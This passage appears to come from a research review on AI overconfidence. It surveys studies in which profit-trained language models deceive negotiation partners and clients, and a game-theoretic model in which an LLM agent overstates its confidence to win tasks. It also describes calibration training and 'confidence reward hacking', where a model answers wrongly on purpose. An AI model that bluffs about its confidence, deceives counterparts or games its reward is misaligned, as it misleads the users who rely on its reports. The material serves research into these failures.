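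The simulated audience also could not punish false claims. No customer received the watch case, looked up its material or remembered a seller that had let them down, so the study covers only the period before errors are discovered. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims, which might reduce the harm, as feedback did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

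### Training for profit in other markets

Research published in 2026 has extended the idea to other markets but has not repeated El and Zou's tasks. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, one of the models El and Zou used, to haggle. A buyer and a seller each had a price limit for an item such as a kilogram of rice, and they exchanged offers and messages until they agreed or ran out of rounds. The trained side was rewarded only for its share of the gap between the two limits. GPT-5.2, which could see both limits, rated how honest each side was about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness.

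Training on profit alone lowered the buyer's honesty by 0.35 and the seller's by up to 0.72. Prices moved in favour of the trained side, and in one version the seller's average price exceeded the most the untrained buyer was supposed to pay. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the buyer and seller together, the two closed fewer deals and lost up to 14% of the possible gains from trade.

This experiment comes closer to showing that a model's messages earn it money. When the researchers removed the messages and left only the offers, the trained buyer's price advantage fell from 22% of the gap to 1%. A trained seller kept its better prices but reached a deal in only 2.5% of negotiations, down from 63%. Misleading the other side did not always help, however. Among five untrained models, the side that knew both limits regularly misled the other but still got the smaller share, apparently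 because it bargained too softly.

A model's behavior can also change without any training of its parameters. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had models compete for contracts by describing their abilities to a simulated client, who saw only their public statements. Afterwards, each model reviewed the contest and rewrote its own instructions. When the rules allowed deception, one revision raised the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max from 12% to 56%, and its false claims became more frequent. Even when the instructions did not mention deception, the models made at least one false claim in 84% or more of single-round bids.

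Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that no rare alternative can displace. A single revision can't establish that. A test would need many rounds in which honest bidders enter a population of deceptive ones and fail to spread, and probably a client who can remember which contractors failed to deliver.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) includes the control that El and Zou's design lacks, because it trained models towards opposite goals. Qwen3.5-27B was deceptive in 21% of cases before training, 23–25% after training that favoured the business's interests, and 17–18% after training that favoured honesty. The direction of the change depended on what the training rewarded, but the differences are small and the paper treats them only as directional evidence.

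All three studies concern deception more than overconfidence. A seller that misstates its price limit has the true figure, as does a bidder that has read its own profile. Both are bluffing, in the contest models' sense. The model that wrote the watch-case pitch lacked the relevant fact, so El and Zou's sales task is the better starting point for testing calibration.

### A direct test

Suppose researchers hide part of each product listing and have a model answer customers' questions about the hidden part, such as whether the case is silicone. For each question, the model gives its best guess in two versions, one stated plainly and one with a probability attached. Both versions make the same claim, so they are equally accurate, and customers can choose between them only on expressed confidence. The researchers train the model on the chosen versions, repeat this for several rounds, and compare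 its stated confidence with its accuracy after each one. (They would need to establish beforehand what probability readers attach to a plain statement.)

A control model would train on versions picked at random instead of by customers. Suppose both models are right 70% of the time and start out expressing 70% confidence. If the model trained on customers' picks rises to 90% confidence while the control stays at 70%, the customers' choices have produced 20 points of overconfidence.

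In another condition, customers would learn what the case was made of and see each seller's record before choosing again. If the models' confidence rose when customers lacked that record and fell back when they had it, the calibration hypothesis would hold for trained models as well as for human advisers. Some of the customers should be people, because a language model playing a customer may have the same bias against hedges that Fein and colleagues measured in reward models. The researchers could also vary how many purchases a customer makes before seeing the record, to find out how long the delay must be for overconfidence to spread.

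## A repeated game in which the AI is paid only when it is trusted

El and Zou's simulated customers each bought only once. A company that expects to serve the same customer again has more to lose by exaggerating. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that serves the same user repeatedly and earns a fee only when the user trusts it with a task. In this model, concern for its reputation can limit the agent's exaggeration but does not eliminate it.

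The agent in this model knows its true chance of success. When it exaggerates, it is bluffing, unlike the rivals in Johnson and Fowler's contest, who sincerely overrated themselves.

### When a user should delegate

A user has a series of tasks, such as features to add to a program, each worth $10 to her when finished. She can do a task herself, which always works but costs her $4 in effort, or pay an AI agent $1 to try. Doing it herself leaves her with $6. Delegating leaves her with 10p − 1 dollars on average, where p is the agent's chance of success, so she should delegate if p is above 70%. In general, the threshold is 1 − (e − c)/r, where r is the value of the task, e the cost of her effort and c the fee.

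Suppose half of the tasks are easy for the agent and half are hard. It succeeds at 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and only the agent can tell which are which. Before the user decides whether to delegate a task, the agent reports high or low confidence. An honest agent always tells the truth. A strategic agent reports whatever earns it the most in fees, and it keeps the fee even if it fails. The user doesn't know which kind of agent she has or its ability, meaning how often it finds a task easy. She learns whether the agent can do a task only if she delegates it.

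In the final round, a strategic agent has no future business to protect, so it always reports high confidence if that wins the job. Imagine 100 agents, half of them honest, each with one task. The 50 honest agents report high confidence on their 25 easy tasks. The 50 strategic agents report it on all their tasks, 25 easy and 25 hard. The agents would therefore succeed at (45 + 7.5)/75 = 70% of the 75 tasks with a high report, which is exactly the user's threshold. If only 40 of the agents were honest, the rate would be 67.5%, and she should do every task herself. She should therefore trust a high report only if at least half of the agents are honest.

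Paying the agent only when it succeeds would not remove the incentive to bluff. On a hard task, a bluff would still earn it 30 cents on average, while an honest report would earn nothing.

### Why honesty is not an equilibrium

In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy, and the user's beliefs match what agents do. Honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium, even before the final round. If the user believed that every agent told the truth, she would put a failure after a confident report down to bad luck, because agents fail at 10% of easy tasks. A strategic agent would then gain by bluffing on a hard task, since it would collect the dollar and keep its reputation for honesty.

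Once the user expects some bluffing, a failure does count against the agent. Arghal and colleagues analyse two rounds, the second of which represents all the agent's future business. How much the agent risks by bluffing depends on the user's initial trust in it.

The worked example shows this most simply if all agents have the same ability. Strategic agents that bluff on every hard task report high confidence on all their tasks and fail at 40% of them. Honest agents report high confidence on half of their tasks and fail at a tenth of those, so a failed high report comes from 5% of their tasks. A failed high report therefore divides the odds that the agent is honest by eight. Even a successful high report lowers those odds slightly, because it comes from 60% of a strategic agent's tasks and 45% of an honest one's. The table applies this to a user who trusts high reports only when the chance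 that the agent is honest is at least 50%.

| Initial chance that the agent is honest | Trust after a failed high report | Trust after a successful high report | When strategic agents bluff on every hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–57% | Lost | Lost | If the current fee is worth more than all future fees |
| 57–89% | Lost | Kept | If the current fee is worth more than 70% of future fees |
| Above 89% | Kept | Kept | Always |

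In the middle row, a bluff on a hard task earns $1 now but has a 70% chance of failing, in which case the agent loses its future business. If that business consists of one more $1 fee, the bluff gains 30 cents on average. If the future business is worth $10, the bluff loses $6 on average. An agent with a lot of future business therefore has a reason not to bluff, as long as one failure could lose it the user's trust. An agent with an excellent reputation can keep that trust after a failure, so it bluffs however much future business it has.

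(When ability also varies, a success raises the user's estimate of the agent's ability while lowering her estimate of its honesty. The boundaries then move, and the range in the top row can become very narrow.)

Even when reputation restrains strategic agents, they still bluff sometimes. If they never did, the user would go back to forgiving failures, and agents would gain from bluffing again. They settle at a rate that leaves her indifferent between trusting and distrusting an agent that has failed, so they bluff more when she starts out more trusting. In the example, they bluff on 19% of hard tasks if she is initially 70% sure that the agent is honest, and on 43% if she is 80% sure.

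The user becomes more forgiving when future business is more valuable, but these rates do not fall. If future fees are worth ten times the current one, she trusts an agent again about 86% of the time after it fails, which makes bluffing and honesty equally profitable for the agent.

### When agents hide their confidence

Strategic agents can also gain by understating their confidence, but only if honest agents are in the minority. Suppose strategic agents report low confidence on all their easy tasks and high confidence on some of their hard ones. If there are enough of them, a low report becomes better evidence of an easy task than a high one, and a user who knows this may delegate after low reports. Honest agents have the opposite effect, because they always report high confidence on easy tasks. When most agents are honest, this strategy cannot work, whatever the fee, the effort or the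 value of the task.

In these equilibria, agents understate their confidence on easy tasks and overstate it on some hard ones, so a user who took their reports at face value would be misled in both cases. These equilibria probably matter little in practice, because they require a user who treats lower confidence as a sign that the agent is more likely to succeed. That is the opposite of the confidence heuristic that Price and Stone described.

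### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent, using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025. The prompt stated the model's true chance of success for the task, either 85% or 15%, so it could not exaggerate by mistake. The user's threshold for delegating was 60%. The researchers created 100 situations by varying how honest and able the user thought the agent was and how much the current round counted. In each situation, they asked the model about each kind of task 20 times.

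The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It almost never understated its confidence, reporting high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks.

These bluffs are not evidence that the model would exaggerate on its own initiative. The prompt told it that it was strategic, that a strategic agent's signal need not match the truth, and that it should choose the signal with the highest payoff. In effect, the experiment measured how well a model would pursue fees if its developer gave it that goal. The bluffing rate also varied with the prompt, from 56% to 86% across five versions, so the headline figure of 56% is the lowest.

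The next table compares the model's bluffing with the theory's predictions in the 64 situations where the user would still act on a high report even if every strategic agent bluffed. The columns show how much of the agent's total payoff came from the current round.

| After a failed bluff, trust is | Bluffing rate | Weight 5% | Weight 25% | Weight 45% | Weight 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
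| Kept | Theory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lost | Model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Lost | Theory | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

When the agent would lose its reputation if it failed, the theory predicts a jump in bluffing once the weight passes 46%. The model's bluffing rate did rise between 45% and 65%. But it rose just as much when the agent's reputation was safe, where the theory predicts bluffing every time, so the model behaved as if its reputation were always at risk.

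The model's forecasts help explain this. Before each choice, the prompt required it to estimate the fee it could expect from each report, both in that round and in the next. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model estimated the chance at 68% on average. When its next fee was guaranteed, its estimate was less than half that fee. It nearly always chose the report that its estimates favoured. A model that estimated its users' trust more accurately would therefore have bluffed more.

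### Confidence on real questions

In a second experiment, the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions both in an ordinary prompt and as the agent in the game, stating its confidence each time. The results cover 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions.

| Measure | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
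| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| Confidence in right answers minus confidence in wrong ones (points) | 28.5 | 13.9 |
| Accuracy when at least 90% confident | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, mostly because the model got more questions wrong. Its stated confidence rose by 3.5 points and its accuracy fell by 6.1, so less than half of the added overconfidence is exaggeration in the game's sense. Arghal and colleagues could not establish why accuracy fell. They tried a shorter prompt, removed a limit on length and dropped the instruction to reason about the game, but accuracy still fell each time.

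The model's confidence also became much less informative in the game, where more than half of its reports were exactly 100%. If a user had checked only the answers with confidence below 90%, 26% of the answers they accepted unchecked would have been wrong, compared with 13% under the plain prompt.

In the game, the model claimed at least 60% confidence on 65% of the questions where its plain confidence was below 60%. Some of this rise could be chance, because a model that gives an unusually low figure once will often give a higher one when asked again. A control that repeated the plain prompt would have shown how much of the rise was chance.

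### What the bluffs cost the user

In the worked example, a user with an honest agent would delegate only the easy tasks and end up with an average of $7 per task, $1 more than she would make alone. If every agent were strategic and she believed every report, she would delegate everything and get $5. That is $2 less than with an honest agent, or 200% of the $1 she could have gained. If she knew that every agent was bluffing, she would ignore the reports, do the work herself and get $6. She would still be $1 worse off than with an honest agent, because she could no longer use the reports to identify the easy tasks.

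Arghal and colleagues made the same calculation using the language model's measured bluffing rates. A trusting user would lose 68% of the gains from delegating to honest agents. Of this loss, 71% comes from missing information that scepticism cannot restore, so a user who knew exactly how often agents bluffed would still lose almost half of those gains.

The 68% loss is a calculation about idealised users. It averages over populations in which 10% to 90% of agents are honest, with no evidence about which share is realistic. It also assumes that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, where about two thirds of the loss occurs. Other prompts gave losses of up to 85%.

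Exaggeration does less damage when agents are more capable, and an exaggerating assistant can be worth using if it is accurate enough. Suppose every agent is strategic, able agents find 80% of tasks easy, and the rest find only 20% easy. A trusting user is then worse off than with no agent unless at least 64% of agents are able. Even if all agents are able, she loses 36% of what she would have gained from honest reports.

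### What the game leaves out

The Confidence Game has one agent and no rival. A user who stops trusting the agent goes back to doing the work herself, and nobody copies a successful strategy. The game therefore isolates the effect of rewarding an agent for being trusted. It suggests that even a monopolist would have a reason to exaggerate.

It also makes reputation more effective than it may be for a chatbot, because the user always sees whether a delegated task succeeded. In the game, a high report exposes the agent to a test. In the weight-guessing experiments by Sah and colleagues, by contrast, people checked confident advisers less often than unsure ones. The difference matters a great deal for the agent's incentives. With future business worth $10, a bluff that fails 70% of the time normally costs far more than the $1 it earns. But if the user notices fewer than one failure in seven,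 the expected loss falls below $1 and bluffing pays. (This ignores how unseen failures might change her beliefs.)

### Rivals that can lose a customer

Adding competition can strengthen the role of reputation. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models companies that buy answers from AI developers, check them and resell them. A user pays a fixed price each period and can't see how much the company checks. She stays until she receives a hallucinated answer, then leaves for good.

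The company checks only if doing so protects enough future profit:

cost of checking ≤ δ × (error rate without checking − error rate with checking) × value of keeping the customer

Here δ is the value today of a dollar earned next period. If companies ignored the future, δ would be zero and they would check nothing. Competition lowers prices, but only until this condition just holds. A company that made no profit on a customer would have no reason to fear losing her, so the price has to include a margin that makes her worth keeping.

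Iyidogan and Ozkes also find that companies check more when more of their users have a lot at stake, as in law and medicine. But their example contains an arithmetic slip. The error rate is h₀ × e^(−0.7x), where h₀ is the developer's original error rate and x is the effort spent on checking. They write that the rate falls below 2% when effort levels off at about 1.97. At that effort, e^(−0.7x) is about 0.25, so the cheaper AI model's error rate falls from 20% to 5.0%, and the more expensive model's falls from 13% to 3.3%. Getting the cheaper model below 2% would take an effort of about 3.3 and cost almost three times as much.

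The slip doesn't affect the general argument. Checking levels off because every company in the paper's model offers a single contract that both kinds of user must accept, so users with little at stake limit how much checking anyone gets. With the cheaper AI model and an effort of 1.97, the formula gives a corrected price of about 0.87, almost exactly what an answer is worth to those users. An answer is worth about 2.35 to users with a lot at stake. Separate contracts for lawyers and casual users could presumably support more checking.

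The result depends on users noticing errors. If they noticed only one in ten, each check would protect far less future profit, and companies would need a much larger margin to keep checking. By the same formulas, the price for the same effort would be about 2.40, slightly more than even the high-stakes user would pay, so companies would have to check less.

Companies in this model also never state their confidence. They can lower their error rate, but they can't keep a customer by warning her that an answer is doubtful. The model therefore supports the view that reputation can improve accuracy, but it doesn't show whether reputation improves calibration.

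### Rivals with opposing biases

Competition can also protect users by setting one provider's bias against another's. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI systems made by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get better but also wants to sell its own drug.

Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, and 60% of patients do better on A. The right drug is worth 1 to a patient and the wrong one 0.5. A company values the patient's health as much as the doctor does and gets an extra 0.8 when she prescribes its drug. The table compares a market in which she always prescribes A with one in which an AI system tells her the right drug for each patient.

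| Advice | Value to the doctor | Value to company A | Value to company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prescribe A | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Prescribe the right drug | 1.00 | 1.48 | 1.32 |

Company A would rather keep the doctor uninformed, but Company B gains from telling her the truth, so it has a reason to release an honest AI system. The doctor then chooses that system because it serves her patients better, so biased advice can't last.

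The general argument is the same. If some weighted average of the providers' interests matches the user's, advice that is better for her raises that average, so at least one provider must gain from offering it. Collina and colleagues prove that, in any equilibrium where the user evaluates all the systems and then picks the best, she does almost as well as she would with a perfectly aligned one. If the weighted average differs from her interests by at most ε, she loses at most 2ε.

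In small simulated markets with up to six providers, users always did at least as well as this bound. Going from one provider to two often brought a large improvement. The matching condition looks easier to meet than aligning any single system. In a test that used prompts to create 100 differently biased movie raters, the best weighted average had about 71% less squared error than the best individual rater.

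The protection is weaker against overconfidence, because that bias may be common to all providers. A drug company's gain from a biased prescription is its rival's loss, so the biases cancel in the average. But suppose every AI vendor wants users to act on its answers without checking them, and puts an extra value of b on this. The average then contains the same b, however many such vendors there are, and the theorem allows the user to lose as much as b. Competition could still protect the user, but this argument no longer guarantees it. A provider that made money when users checked answers would have the opposite bias, and its entry could restore the guarantee.

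The model also assumes that the user knows how each system behaves, draws correct conclusions from what it says and can work out which one serves her best. If an assistant always said "95%" when its accuracy was 80%, she would read its 95% as 80%. The researchers acknowledge that real users may not be able to do this. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues could not, and kept following an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row.

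Providers also have unusual goals, in that they care about what the user does, whichever system she consults, and gain nothing merely from being chosen. A real vendor earns subscriptions by being chosen. That motive would push vendors towards better advice if the user judged usefulness perfectly, but towards sounding sure if she judged by tone.

The guarantee can also fail when users differ. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that every user can still get nearly the best available advice if providers tailor their systems to individuals. If each provider must offer everyone the same system, there are equilibria in which users learn essentially nothing useful. A provider may withhold information that would help most users because it dislikes how some users would act on it. A stronger condition on providers' interests and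 some further assumptions restore the guarantee.

### Market share without accuracy

Even when users care only about getting the right answer, the provider with the most customers need not be the most accurate. In Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, each user chooses among the providers that are right about her own case. If several are right she picks one at random, and if none is she goes without. With two providers, each one's market share is

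½ × (its accuracy + the share of users for whom only it is right)

Suppose two providers are right about the same 80% of users, so each gets 40% of the market. If one switches to a system that is right about only 70% of users, but these include the 20% both had been getting wrong, its share rises to ½ × (70% + 20%) = 45%. Its rival's share also rises, to 55%, and every user now has at least one provider that is right about them.

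The gap between accuracy and market share can be larger with three providers. In one of Einav and Rosenfeld's simulations, which used data on whether criminal defendants were later rearrested, the largest provider had 36% of the market although it was right about fewer than half of the users. For 28.5% of users, it was the only one that was right. The other two were much more accurate, but they were mostly right about the same users and had to share them.

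This market often served users well. With the same data and a simpler type of classifier, two providers together could serve 85% of users, and five served everyone. Einav and Rosenfeld stress that the benefit depends on providers sharing information about their systems and on users choosing well. Rivals may also specialise less than these simulations suggest. According to *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026), Raghavan found in 2024 that competing generative models tend towards similar content, although stronger competition can counteract this.

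In this game, market share and accuracy diverge because providers specialise, and confidence plays no part. The researchers assume that users find a provider that is right about them, without modelling how, and defend this as a simplified picture of reputation, learning from others and hindsight. A provider that is right less than half the time does no harm, because nobody relies on its wrong answers. If users could not tell when it was wrong, the same provider would mislead most of the people who tried it.

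Providers in the model also have no reason to admit doubt. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both lose the user, so a provider loses nothing by guessing, just as an AI model loses nothing by guessing on a benchmark that counts only right answers. Guessing would hurt a provider only if an error also drove away users whom it would otherwise have served correctly. Iyidogan and Ozkes include such a penalty in their model, where one hallucination ends the relationship.

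### Adding a rival to the Confidence Game

None of these models combines stated confidence, reputation and a choice between rivals. The worked example suggests what might happen if one did. Suppose a user is 95% sure that her agent is honest, and it fails after reporting high confidence. If strategic agents always bluff, she becomes only about 70% sure. With no rival available, she keeps trusting it, because 70% is above the 50% she needs. If she were also 95% sure that a second agent of the same ability was honest, she would switch to it. Competition could therefore discourage bluffing by agents that users would otherwise keep trusting after a failure.

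But a rival could also give an agent a new reason to exaggerate. In the original game, an agent can report only high or low confidence, but with a percentage scale, rivals could push each other's claims upward, as in Radzevick and Moore's market. Sounding surer can win a job immediately, while the penalty comes only when a task fails and the user notices. If she notices only one failure in ten, the threat of switching loses most of its deterrent effect, but a higher claim can still win every new job.

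## Training that rewards a model for stating its true confidence

In models of repeated dealings, an AI system loses by exaggerating only when a user notices a failure. A developer can penalise exaggeration much earlier, during training, by asking questions with known answers and scoring the system's stated confidence along with its answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* with almost no loss of accuracy.

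### How the reward works

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Developers usually train them with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward encourages guessing, just as a benchmark that counts only right answers does, and does nothing to correct overconfidence.

Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence, q, after each answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

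reward = C − (q − C)²

Here C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 60%, a right answer earns 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 and a wrong one earns −0.6² = −0.36, for an average of 0.36. If it states 100%, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, for an average of 0.20. For any chance p of being right, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)²

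The second term is the loss from misreporting, which is zero only when q = p. An honest model therefore receives an average reward of p², so raising its chance of being right from 60% to 70% still increases its average reward from 0.36 to 0.49.

The gain is much smaller on hard questions. Going from a 5% to a 10% chance of being right adds 0.05 under the ordinary reward but only 0.0075 under this one. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also notes that a right answer given with 0% confidence earns no more than a wrong one, and proposes a larger reward for right answers. If this alternative weights the confidence scores for right and wrong answers equally, by b, an honest model with probability p of being right earns p + bp² on average. Raising p then always increases the average reward at least as much as it would under the ordinary reward.

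### When the penalty is too large

If a developer doubles the Brier penalty, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct earns an average reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, so the model would do better giving one whenever its best answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and report producing it in practice. The table shows the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on questions about supplied texts, some of which lacked the information needed to answer.

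| Reward in training | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The theory is a poor predictor of when a model will give up. The doubled penalty reduced accuracy almost to zero at every level of difficulty on one set of mathematics problems, but made hardly any difference on another, even on hard problems that the model solved only about a third of the time. The single penalty lowered accuracy by about two percentage points at most. But a different reward that is also safe in theory lowered it by 13 to 20 points on the first set of problems, so developers can't rely on the proof alone.

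A toy experiment by Damani and colleagues shows that a model can be well calibrated without being accurate. The model had to predict a random draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. With a logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%, it learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, leaving it perfectly calibrated but never right. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02.

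### Accuracy and calibration after training

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which each require facts from two paragraphs to answer. Damani and colleagues removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to doubt its answer. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence level.

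They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other tests, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
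| Correctness only, plus a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that claims 100% confidence in every answer and is right 63% of the time has a calibration error of 0.37. The model trained only on correctness did almost exactly this, so its confidence did not indicate which answers were wrong. After training with the Brier penalty, the model was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one about 69% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so its confidence is useful but still leaves many errors unflagged.

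Most of the improvement comes from the reward. When Damani and colleagues merely told the correctness-trained model to analyse its own uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Two other models kept their accuracy too, but one of them benefited less. On HotpotQA, the error of OLMo-2-7B fell from 0.38 to 0.09, while that of the newer Qwen3-8B fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* suggests one possible obstacle. In this kind of training, a model writes several responses to each question and learns to favour those that score best, so it learns only from confidence levels that it already produces. If every response claims 95%, training has no 60% claim to reinforce. (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about such methods in general.)

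### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

A developer can avoid the risk of deliberate errors by fixing the answer first and training only the confidence that follows it. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewarding Doubt* with a logarithmic score, which punishes extreme overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score. The penalty for a wrong answer at 99% confidence is five times the penalty at 60%, compared with 2.7 times under the Brier score. They capped the penalty to keep it finite.

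On trivia questions, Llama-3-8B's calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02, and its accuracy stayed at 63%. But this method can't teach a model to answer better, and joint training may also calibrate it better. When Damani and colleagues applied a Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence of a model they had already trained for correctness, its calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 when they trained everything together.

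Both methods need an answer key, which a developer doesn't have for most conversations. The earlier work by Leng and colleagues doesn't need one. Besides retraining the reward model, they tried adjusting its scores during training:

adjusted score = s + 2(s − a)(q − 0.5)

Here s is the reward model's score for the answer with the stated confidence removed, and a is a running average of such scores. At 90% confidence, an answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 points, and one that scores 1 point below average loses 0.8.

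This reduced Llama-3-8B's calibration error on commonsense questions from 0.17 to 0.05. But the adjustment is not a proper scoring rule. Because it is linear in q, the best claim is always 100% for an answer expected to score above average and 0% for any other, never an intermediate value such as 60%. It also relies on the reward model to score good answers highly. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' comparison on trivia, the method left a calibration error of 0.36, no better than the untrained model's.

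### Agents that predict their own failure

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as web search, can be more overconfident than chatbots. When Xuan and colleagues trained a small model to search for answers, its average confidence in its wrong answers to HotpotQA questions rose from 86% to 97%, perhaps because it treated whatever the search returned as correct. When they trained it to run code on mathematics problems, its confidence in wrong answers fell, from 97% to 89% on one test. Code that fails gives the model direct evidence of an error, which it doesn't get from a misleading web page.

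Adding a calibration reward cut the search agents' calibration error by up to 68%. The improvement carried over from a stored copy of Wikipedia to live web search.

An agent's user often needs to know whether the whole task will succeed, rather than whether the latest step was right. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had an agent doing simulated household tasks state its probability of overall success at every step, and scored each estimate against the final outcome. The agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, with no loss in task success.

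The agent mainly learned which tasks were too hard for it. It was much worse at telling a successful attempt from a failing one at the same task. A company could therefore use the agent's confidence to decide which jobs to hand to a person at the start, but could rely on it less to decide when to stop a failing job.

All these experiments used small models, with at most about 14 billion parameters. Bani-Harouni and colleagues expect similar results from larger models but lacked the computing power to test them.

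### From a number to ordinary prose

An answer's wording can be overconfident even if the answer ends with a calibrated confidence estimate. A model could write "The bridge opened in 1932" and then state 60% confidence, and a company could show users the sentence without the number. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model to calibrate the wording itself. They define a text as calibrated if people who rely on it make calibrated predictions about the facts.

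Llama 2 7B first wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model summarised them with statements of confidence based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band, for example, the summary might express 90% confidence in that claim. Llama then learned to write such summaries directly.

In the second stage, Llama wrote a paragraph without seeing the question that would follow. A simulated reader used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers, and Llama's reward rose with the probability given to the correct one. Llama could therefore increase its reward by stating doubt clearly where its facts were uncertain.

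Readers' predictions were at least as accurate as those made with a version of Llama trained only to be factual, and much better calibrated. This held for human and simulated readers on trivia, and for simulated readers on science and medicine. It also carried over to biographies, which the model had not been trained to write.

A model that is well calibrated on average can still make confident errors. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model was unsure whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland, though he is South African. It gave a 90% chance that he had won design awards including the Loeb Award, which is a prize for business journalism. Band and colleagues also found that their models made more claims that were correct but imprecise. This raised measured accuracy, but a reader might find such a biography less informative, even if more honest.

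The human readers were told to ignore what they already knew and rely on the text. The experiment therefore shows that people can extract calibrated probabilities from such prose, but not that they would choose to read it.

### Whether calibration lasts

Calibration training usually helps on new topics but leaves substantial errors. Damani and colleagues' model had an average calibration error of 0.21 on the six unfamiliar tests, which was half the base model's error but seven times its own error on HotpotQA. Training on trivia reduced the error of Bani-Harouni and colleagues' model on medical questions from 0.45 to 0.11, but the model did not improve on commonsense questions, where its error was 0.28 before training and 0.29 after.

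A single test can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. The model that Damani and colleagues trained for correctness seemed well calibrated on one commonsense test because it always claimed 85% to 100% confidence and happened to be right about 90% of the time.

Further training can undo calibration. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that teaching models new tasks generally worsened the Brier score of their stated confidence, by 14.7 points in one case. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that the usefulness of confidence scores could change considerably after one more pass through the training data. A developer who calibrates a model and then keeps training it would have to retest its calibration before each release.

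The evidence on preference training is less direct because the experiments used models that had not been trained with a calibration reward. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers. The model's calibration worsened, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the model often did not agree with the planted answers. The paper suggests that the model's existing training may have protected it. A more relevant test would start with a model trained on a calibration reward, put it through normal preference training, and measure how much of the improvement remained.

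Developers may be able to restore a model's calibration after reinforcement learning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that training on correct examples did so in a 4-billion-parameter model. Developers could also train for calibration last, but Damani and colleagues got weaker results with that order, which suggests that it may work less well. A more basic reason to expect calibration to erode, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, is that training improves what developers measure, and they generally don't measure calibration.

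### What a developer gives up

A developer that adopts a calibration reward loses little on benchmarks. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 0.9 points lower. The model still answers every question, so it doesn't lose points by abstaining on tests that count only right answers.

In one version of the mathematics training, Damani and colleagues first showed the model 500 examples of how to analyse uncertainty. This improved its calibration but reduced its accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training. The model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to its instructions raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

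The calibrated model also costs more to run. It wrote an average of 249 tokens per HotpotQA question, compared with 92 for the ordinary model, mostly because it analysed its uncertainty. Without that analysis, it wrote 113 tokens but had a larger calibration error, 0.09. Companies that serve millions of users might accept the larger error to generate less text.

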